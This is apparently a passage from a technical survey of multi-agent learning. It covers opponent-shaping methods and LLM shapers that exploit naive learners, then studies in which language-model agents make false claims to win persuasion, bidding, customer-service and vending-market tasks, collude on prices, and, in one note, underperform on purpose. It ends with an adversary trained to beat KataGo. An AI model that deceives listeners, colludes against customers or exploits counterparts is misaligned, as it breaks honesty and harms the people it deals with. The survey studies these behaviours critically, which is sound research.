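An obvious remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both agents' payoffs. In the single-round game of Foerster and colleagues, this sum is $p + q - 4$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is +1. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, so training gives an agent no incentive to stop cooperating with a defector.

In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum. Against agents trained on their own reward, they earned only 17.5, while their opponents earned 50.6. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had already found the same weakness in small networks that bargained over items. Their agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate.

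Rewarding each agent with the sum of all agents' rewards suits a designer who controls every agent in the system. If an agent will meet agents the designer doesn't control, it needs to cooperate on condition that they do too.

### LOLA: looking ahead through the opponent's update

Foerster and colleagues obtained conditional cooperation without changing anyone's reward. Their method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, the first example of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own actions change what the others learn. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two agents' weights. A naive agent 1 maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent maximises its return after agent 2 has made one naive update with step size $\eta$:

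$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

For small steps, and with $\delta$ as the LOLA agent's own step size, this leads to the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta \, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^\top \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The term with $\delta$ alone is the naive gradient. In the other term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return, and the mixed derivative measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns.

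In a single round, $V_2 = 2p - q - 2$ has no mixed derivative, so a LOLA agent defects like any other. In the repeated game, the mixed derivative can be nonzero. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, and agent 1's probability of cooperating is higher by $r$ after agent 2 has cooperated. By the earlier calculation, agent 2's return changes with $q$ at a rate of $2\gamma r - 1$ per round. Raising $r$ increases this rate, and agent 1 benefits when $q$ rises, so the additional term favours a higher $r$. Once $r$ exceeds $1/(2\gamma)$, a naive agent 2 starts learning to cooperate. The naive term still favours defection by agent 1, so the look-ahead works only if $\eta$ is large enough.

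Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and in most runs they learned tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. These agents could read each other's weights. When they had to estimate the weights from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran LOLA on a version of chicken where both players lose 100 in a crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve.

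### M-FOS: an outer loop over whole games

LOLA looks only one update ahead. The method of Lu and colleagues, M-FOS, makes the opponent's whole course of learning part of a larger game. One step of this larger game is a complete episode of the ordinary one. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy $\phi_2$ by its own learning rule, and an outer policy chooses agent 1's next policy $\phi_1$. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search then adjusts the outer policy to maximise

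$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} V_1(\phi_1^t, \phi_2^t)$$

where $T$ was 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS does not need the opponent's gradients or a model of how it learns. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop accidentally taught agents to give up reward now for better conditions later. M-FOS uses an outer loop for exactly this purpose, with the opponent's future policy as the condition to improve.

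Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. Each row gives that learner's average reward per round.

| Learner | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.98 | −1.52 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −1.01 |

Two M-FOS agents cooperate, mostly by tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained these agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents, because training two M-FOS agents together from the start is unstable.

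Against other learners, M-FOS scores higher than it would under mutual cooperation. It plays tit-for-tat until a naive opponent has become cooperative, then alternates between defecting and a policy that resembles extortion. An extortion strategy keeps cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but takes most of the gain. The naive learner ends up with less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting, because its updates are too small to keep up with M-FOS's changing policy.

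The result against LOLA is less solid than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues report the result from the better of two outer search methods. Evolutionary search found the strategy that earned −0.73, whereas with reinforcement learning M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, earning −1.03 and −1.02.

### Advantage Alignment term by term

LOLA and M-FOS are poorly suited to large models because LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of weights and M-FOS has to learn a policy for choosing policies. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by assuming that the opponent prefers actions with a higher expected return. The agent can then influence the opponent by changing those returns. For example, if the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, the opponent's expected return from defecting falls, and it learns to defect less. Training for the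 Coin Game took two hours on one GPU, compared with eight for the improved version of LOLA in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022).

Duque and colleagues simplified this further. Advantage Alignment is a policy gradient in which the following quantity replaces agent 1's advantage at step $t$:

$$A_t^* = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1 \Big) A_t^2$$

- $A_t^1$ is how much better the action turned out for agent 1 than it expected. On its own, it gives the naive update.
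- The sum in brackets shows how well the earlier steps went for agent 1, with more weight on recent ones.
- $A_t^2$ is how much better the current step turned out for agent 2 than it expected.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the whole additional term.

The signs of the sum and of $A_t^2$ determine what this term does to the action that agent 1 has just taken.

| Earlier steps for agent 1 | Current step for agent 2 | Effect on the action |
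|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | More likely |
| Good | Bad | Less likely |
| Bad | Good | Less likely |
| Bad | Bad | More likely |

As an invented example, let $\beta$ be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was +1, in the previous step, then $A_t^*$ is $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.62$, and agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If the earlier advantage was −1, $A_t^*$ is −2.62, and agent 1 learns not to cooperate. This behaviour is close to tit-for-tat, although the formula contains no rule about cooperation.

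Duque and colleagues proved that the additional term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not move agents away from one. This protects good outcomes, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term would not help two agents that already always defect.

In the paper's largest test, seven agents gathered apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained selfish agent scores 1, the paper's agent averaged 1.63, and none of the methods compared with it exceeded 0.94. The evaluation followed the rules of an earlier contest and used the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

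### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues applied the formula to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In half of the training games, the opponent was an earlier version of the agent. When playing one another in Split No-Comm, the agents scored 109.8 on average, about 86% of the maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperates, and stopped cooperating with one that always defects.

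The results for Trust-and-Split bring together all three ways of training.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards with summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

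Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation but loses little to a greedy agent. In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze a trained agent and let a new one learn to maximise its own reward against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent was a naive learner, but it learned to cooperate because the frozen agent reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperation the better choice from the start.

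Prompting a model to reciprocate was less effective. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the splitting games.

The training is fragile. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and the model's language also deteriorated in the runs that went badly. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three runs broke down. If the strength $\beta$ is too large, an agent can also learn to do badly on purpose, because making its own advantages negative increases the additional term when the number they are multiplied by is also negative.

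Training also requires the other agent's rewards, although the finished agent can run without them. A team that trains a model against itself already has those rewards, but rival companies would have to share information about what their agents are rewarded for.

### Shapers that exploit

With all of these methods, each agent still maximises only its own reward. A shaper steers its opponent towards whatever benefits the shaper, which may or may not be cooperation. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, demonstrated this steering with two copies of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. One copy is a naive learner that updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updates only after five episodes and maximises its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, so it can observe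 how the opponent changes.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and gave a lone defector 4, so the shaper's 3.96 was nearly the maximum possible. The shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The opponent earned only 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by defecting. One likely reason is that by then it hardly ever tried defecting, so it got little evidence that it would earn more that way.

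The shaper's advantage came from a training objective that extended across the opponent's updates, not from longer memory alone. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a similar count of outcomes within each episode, both learners still ended at 1.00.

The last two rows of the table are the cooperative cases. In the stag hunt, two naive learners usually settled for the safe option, while a shaper brought both agents to the best outcome because its own reward was highest there. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made mutual cooperation its best outcome, as in the stag hunt. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the stable outcome was for the shaper to cooperate while its opponent defected.

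Such exploitation works best on an opponent that cannot do the same. The M-FOS agents that exploited naive learners cooperated with each other. Advantage Alignment also takes more than an equal share from partners that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, it earned 134 while an unconditional cooperator playing against it earned 102.7.

### Whose goal the agents miss

Each agent in these experiments does what its own reward encourages. Whether that reward differs from the designer's goal depends on who owns the agents.

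If one company trains all the agents, it probably wants a high total reward, but naive training doesn't measure the total, so the group has no outer objective. The company can supply one by summing the agents' rewards, provided that no outsider's agent joins the game.

If each agent has a different owner, each owner wants a high return for their own agent. Naive learning also fails these owners, because both agents receive −2 when both could have had −1. The reward is correct, but the learning rule wrongly treats a changing opponent as fixed. Choosing a learning rule then becomes a game between the owners. In the table from Lu and colleagues, M-FOS earns more than the other two methods against every opponent, so both owners would choose it and their agents would cooperate. But an owner who cannot afford M-FOS, or who deploys a fixed model without expecting others to train against it, may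 get only the naive learner's −2.14.

Neither calculation includes anyone outside the game. For example, two shops might let agents set their prices, and the agents might learn to keep prices high and to punish any cut with a cut of their own. The agents would be cooperating successfully by the measures used in these experiments, but customers would pay more.

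## Language models trained to win over an audience

Companies and campaigns can train language models to write adverts, speeches and posts by rewarding the versions that people prefer. Readers often can't tell whether a message they like is true, so this training may also reward false claims. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with simulated customers, voters and social media users.

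The designer wants the message to be both persuasive and true. The prompts include both requirements, but training measures only persuasiveness.

### Three tasks and a simulated audience

In each task, the model writes a short message based on a source text. For sales, it turns an Amazon description of an electronic product into a sales pitch. For elections, it turns a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign speech. For social media, it turns a news article into a post meant to get as many likes as possible. All three prompts include an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

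OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays an audience of 20 personas from a dataset of character biographies. The personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They see the messages but not the source, so they cannot check a claim against it.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source, with some reasoning before each.
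2. Each persona comments on both messages and chooses the one it would buy from, vote for or like.
3. The system keeps the message that most personas chose, together with its reasoning, and discards the other.
4. Gradient descent makes the kept text more probable.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). With $a$ for the source, $m_y$ for the winning message and its reasoning, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, the loss is

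$$L_{RFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\big]$$

The other method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict the comments $t_i$ of all 20 personas:

$$L_{TFB}(\theta) = L_{RFT}(\theta) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. A choice between two pitches shows only which one won, while the comments may reveal which parts appealed to the customers.

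El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared each with its original version on the test sources. The table shows how often the audience preferred the trained version, so 50% is a tie.

| Model and method | Sales (%) | Elections (%) | Social media (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RFT | 50.1 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen, TFB | 50.5 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
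| Llama, RFT | 56.3 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| Llama, TFB | 55.9 | 54.9 | 52.4 |

Qwen hardly improved at sales, but the other results show small to moderate gains.

### How often the messages were misleading

El and Zou measured harm by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source and answer a yes-or-no question, called a probe. The misrepresentation probe covers unfair or deceptive commercial practices, in wording based on US consumer law. The populism probe covers charged phrases such as "take back". The disinformation probe flags any number or quantitative claim that is not in the prompt. The last probe is for encouragement of unsafe, harmful or illegal acts.

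The table gives the percentage of messages flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Probe | Qwen before | Qwen, RFT | Qwen, TFB | Llama before | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
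| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |

The rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and probe. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which decreased with both methods even though its posts became more popular.

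Some of the large relative increases reflect only a few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57% under RFT, but this was a rise from about 9 flagged pitches to 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. Its disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts to 49 under TFB, which is much harder to explain by chance. The reported error ranges come from running each probe three times, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

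The examples range from invention to a change of tone. After TFB, one model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta as 80, when the article said at least 78. A candidate first described as a "defender of our Constitution" was later described as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Such populist language may be undesirable without being false, and El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling.

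The disinformation probe is a rough measure because it flags true numbers that aren't in the source and misses false claims that contain no number. Human labels for 20 messages per probe agreed well with four probes (F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect). The score for harmful encouragement was 0.75, because GPT-4o missed four of ten cases. Each sample had ten harmful and ten harmless messages, whereas most of the measured rates of harm were below 10%. Ten harmless messages are too few to show whether a probe wrongly flags 2% or 3% of harmless messages, which would be enough to distort the lowest rates.

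### Gains and harms from different runs

The abstract combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with RFT, whose rate of misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama with TFB, which gained 5.9 percentage points in sales. For elections, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama with TFB, while the harms come from Qwen with RFT, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from a single run, Qwen with TFB. El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats these pairings.

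The flagged pitches also cannot explain most of the increase in sales. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches by Llama with TFB. If all of these had won and the rest had tied, the model would have won 51.3% of the comparisons, but it won 55.9%. Most of the gain must come from better writing or from exaggeration too mild for the probe to flag. Qwen's misrepresentation rate also rose while its sales hardly changed.

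### A second audience and a test with people

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country. The table averages the relative changes over both models and both methods.

| Probe | Character biographies | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
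| Elections: populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections: disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Gains in popularity were larger with this audience in sales and elections, so a larger gain did not always mean more harm. Misrepresentation and populism increased with both audiences, while the other effects depended on which audience was judging.

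To check whether the sales gains carried over to people, the researchers showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained with TFB. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The significance test gives a p-value of 0.00016, but it treats all 925 choices as independent. Each person made about 24 choices, and 19 people judged each pair, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test is reasonable evidence that the pitches became more appealing to people, but it provides almost no evidence about deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would be misleading.

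### Competition or approval

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but the two competing messages in training are samples from the same model for the same prompt. The system keeps whichever one the audience prefers, and no other company's model reacts to them.

*Moloch's Bargain* does not include a non-competitive control, which would show each persona one message at a time, ask for a score out of ten and keep the higher-scoring message of each pair. If the personas judged consistently, this would mostly keep the same messages as the competitive version. Comparing attempts does not by itself make training a market, since ordinary reinforcement learning also does this when it subtracts an average reward as a baseline. The paper also does not train a model on messages picked at random, which would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning on the model's own text.

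The paper's "race to the bottom" would require sellers to respond to one another. If one seller trains its model, it might win 56% of customers against an untrained rival. If both train, each is back at 50%, and customers read slightly more misleading pitches. That would be a social dilemma like those in the previous section, except that customers would lose too. The experiment measured the advantage of training first, but not whether rivals would then push each other towards more deception.

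Models can also deceive without a rival. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents with a business reason to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. The prompt did not tell the agents to lie. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. False claims counted only if that answer was correct, which reduces the risk of mistaking ignorance for lying. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight areas tested.

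The same work cites studies by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators or manipulate vulnerable users. *The Point of No Return* (2026) collected examples of unprompted deception by four small reasoning models in settings including a car sale and investment advice. Agents also used strategic deception in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining under partial information.

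In each of these cases, the agent's interests conflict with the listener's, and the listener cannot easily check what the agent says. Competition may make deception more common, but deception can occur without it. Training on a commercial reward does not always increase deception. In the customer-service tests, no business-oriented reward raised the deception rate by more than chance variation.

### Bidders that revise their own strategy

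In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions while their weights stay fixed. Two agents bid for a contract from a client played by GPT-4o, which sees only what they say. Another copy of GPT-4o sees each bidder's true abilities and costs and counts the false claims.

In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other needs at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie.

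After a session, the agent learns the result, considers why it won or lost, and writes a new strategy. The table shows the effect of one revision when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won (%), before and after | Sessions with a false claim (%), before and after | False claims per session, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8, 44 | 88, 94 | 3.62, 3.74 |
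| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4, 20 | 84, 92 | 3.02, 3.42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2, 32 | 88, 92 | 3.54, 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6, 48 | 94, 98 | 3.46, 3.92 |
| Grok-4 | 10, 40 | 86, 90 | 3.26, 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4, 36 | 90, 96 | 3.06, 3.54 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that agents drift towards deception as they evolve. But the agents already lied in at least 84% of sessions before any revision, and the number of false claims then rose by at most 16%. Win rates rose at least fourfold, so the extra false claims are unlikely to explain most of the extra wins.

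The win rates are puzzling. The client has to choose one of the two bidders, so their rates should add up to 100%, but before revision no model in either position won more than 12% of the single-turn contests. The share of turns that contain a false claim is also hard to interpret. With only one turn per session, it should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, but for GPT-5 the two figures are 64% and 94%.

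A second experiment, with 10 scenarios and three models, compared three kinds of guidance. Neutral guidance left the agent free to change its strategy. Honest guidance told it not to lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. Deceptive guidance told it to win at all costs. The basic instructions explicitly allowed deception in every condition.

Under neutral guidance, Gemini chose deception in 80% of cases in its written reflections and Qwen did so in 60%, which suggests that many of the lies were deliberate. With honest guidance, Gemini won every contract, but about 40% of turns still contained false claims. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7 under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, but their measure counts false claims, not rhetoric.

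Strategies developed in one scenario were also tested on nine others. With deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen won all nine. With honest guidance, Qwen won 67%, compared with 11% to 22% for agents without a revised strategy. This is some evidence, from very few scenarios, that deceptive strategies transfer better than honest ones.

The paper calls deception "evolutionarily stable", a term from game theory for a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing that would require many generations and attempts by honest agents to spread through a deceptive population, so one revision by one agent cannot establish it. Every contest also had a rival bidder, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeking the client's approval.

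### False claims among competing vending businesses

Agents can make false claims in a competitive market even when they haven't been trained to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20 simulated years of a game in which language models, typically four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses. Each agent starts with $500, sets its own prices, buys stock and can email its competitors. It is told to run the business profitably, and its instructions do not mention deception or collusion.

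The 13 models sent one another 2,583 emails. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65% of these contained false claims, and 21% involved collusion. In one case of collusion, an agent proposed that all competitors charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, much like the price fixing by shops in the previous section.

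Many of the false claims may be mistakes. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and none confirmed an intention to deceive. Such summaries can leave intentions out, so some of the claims may still have been deliberate. For 69 other emails that looked harmless, the reasoning did show deliberate misrepresentation.

The agents often failed to check facts they could have checked. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank record available to the agent. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at the record within the previous simulated day. Excluding the 131 emails with false claims whose reasoning summaries confirmed no intention to deceive lowers the overall rate from 12.6% to 7.5%. Excluding all emails classified as false claims lowers it to 4.4%.

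An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although this result weakened when other models classified the emails. The most profitable models were no more or less likely to send such emails than the rest.

Li and colleagues compared how 12 of the models performed when running a business alone and among competitors. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors. The comparison covered profit, survival and other business results, but not deception. The 12.6% deception rate has no counterpart in the solo game because an agent there has no competitors to email. Agents email suppliers in both versions, so comparing the false claims in those emails would be a more direct test of whether competition affects deception.

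### Remedies

Asking a model to be honest has only a limited effect. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six wordings of an honesty instruction on language models acting as sellers in a marketplace. Under pressure to win, the models still invented product details in 43% to 93% of cases, compared with 82% to 99% without the instruction. The only wording that helped substantially was a warning about the penalty to the seller's reputation. It reduced the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma and Llama were still at 81% and 72%.

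Training for honesty looks more promising. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning on honest behaviour significantly reduced deception while the business incentive remained. Another kind of fine-tuning, which graded the models' deception, did not make lies more frequent under the incentive, but it did make them more successful in conversations without the incentive. This harm would not have shown up if only the number of lies had been measured.

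Model providers can also refuse certain kinds of training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task as unsafe, but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

They also suggest running probes during training to suppress misleading messages, though a model might then learn forms of deception that the probes miss. Another proposal is to use feedback from real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. A cheaper first test would be to show the simulated audience the source text along with the two messages. If false claims then became less common, that would suggest the audience's ignorance had caused much of the problem.

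## Self-play agents that lose to unfamiliar opponents

Self-play can teach an agent the wrong thing even in a board game, where the rules decide who has won. The designers want an agent that plays well against anyone, but training rewards it for beating copies of itself, which have the same blind spots. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than the best human players in ordinary games, yet researchers trained an opponent that beat it 97% of the time, even though that opponent lost to amateurs.

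### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

A rock-paper-scissors learner that responds only to its latest version goes round in a circle, so its hundredth version is no better than its first. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, breaks the circle by responding to the average of all past versions. Let a win count as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and write $n_R$, $n_P$ and $n_S$ for how often the learner has played each move so far. Against this whole history, the three moves would score

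$$\text{rock: } n_S - n_P, \qquad \text{paper: } n_R - n_S, \qquad \text{scissors: } n_P - n_R$$

The learner plays the move with the highest score. If it starts with rock and switches moves when scores tie, it plays rock once, paper twice, then scissors, rock and paper three times each, and so on.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can win per round against this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
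| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0.01 |

The moves keep cycling and only their average settles, so the finished player has to draw at random from the whole history of moves instead of playing the latest response. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Real systems only approximate the idealised process, for example by keeping earlier versions of the agent as opponents, as Piche and colleagues did with their language models.

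### Exploitability

The last column of the table gives the exploitability of each mix, which is how much a best-responding opponent can win beyond what perfect play on both sides would give it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the opponent's expected payoff when it plays $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is its payoff under perfect play, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors.

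Always playing rock is a pure strategy. Paper beats it every time, so its exploitability is 1. A mixed strategy might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against it, paper earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. The best response is therefore paper, and the exploitability is 0.25. Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to 0.

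Nobody can compute the best response in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any opponent that researchers find sets a lower limit on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, then $v$ is 0. The exploitability is then at least $0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946$, out of a maximum of 1, if an opponent wins 97.3% of games.

Czarnecki and colleagues gave some reason to expect a much lower figure for a strong Go program. They argued in 2020 that real games such as Go have fewer cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) at higher levels of skill, so that a player who beats the strong players also beats the weak ones.

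### Training an opponent against KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures the amount of search. The network learns from self-play games to imitate the results of the search and predict the winner.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, an agent whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their method, victim-play, works as follows:

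1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the system gives it a harder opponent, first a later version of KataGo and then one that searches more.

The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the computer rules that KataGo trained under give no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones elsewhere. KataGo passed when its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, and lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train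 KataGo.

A human player might dismiss this as a technicality. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost every game. They repeated the training against this patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's computing power, and obtained an adversary that wins by capturing stones. It also beat the unpatched version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) | Games |
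|---|---|---|
| No search | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 | 50 |
| 10 million | 72 | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 search visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, and 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move in eight of ten losing positions from games against an earlier, weaker adversary. But in five positions from games against the final adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

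### The misjudged rings

A player captures a group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189. A person with only a few months of experience might have found the right move. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

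To check that the ring itself caused the error, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but left the best move and the state of the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

KataGo's developer gives a likely reason for this weakness in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to fix it. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns about ordinary groups does not transfer to rings. The weakness does little harm in training because the opponent shares it and does not exploit it.

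The adversary otherwise plays poorly. Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it ranked at about novice level. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary.

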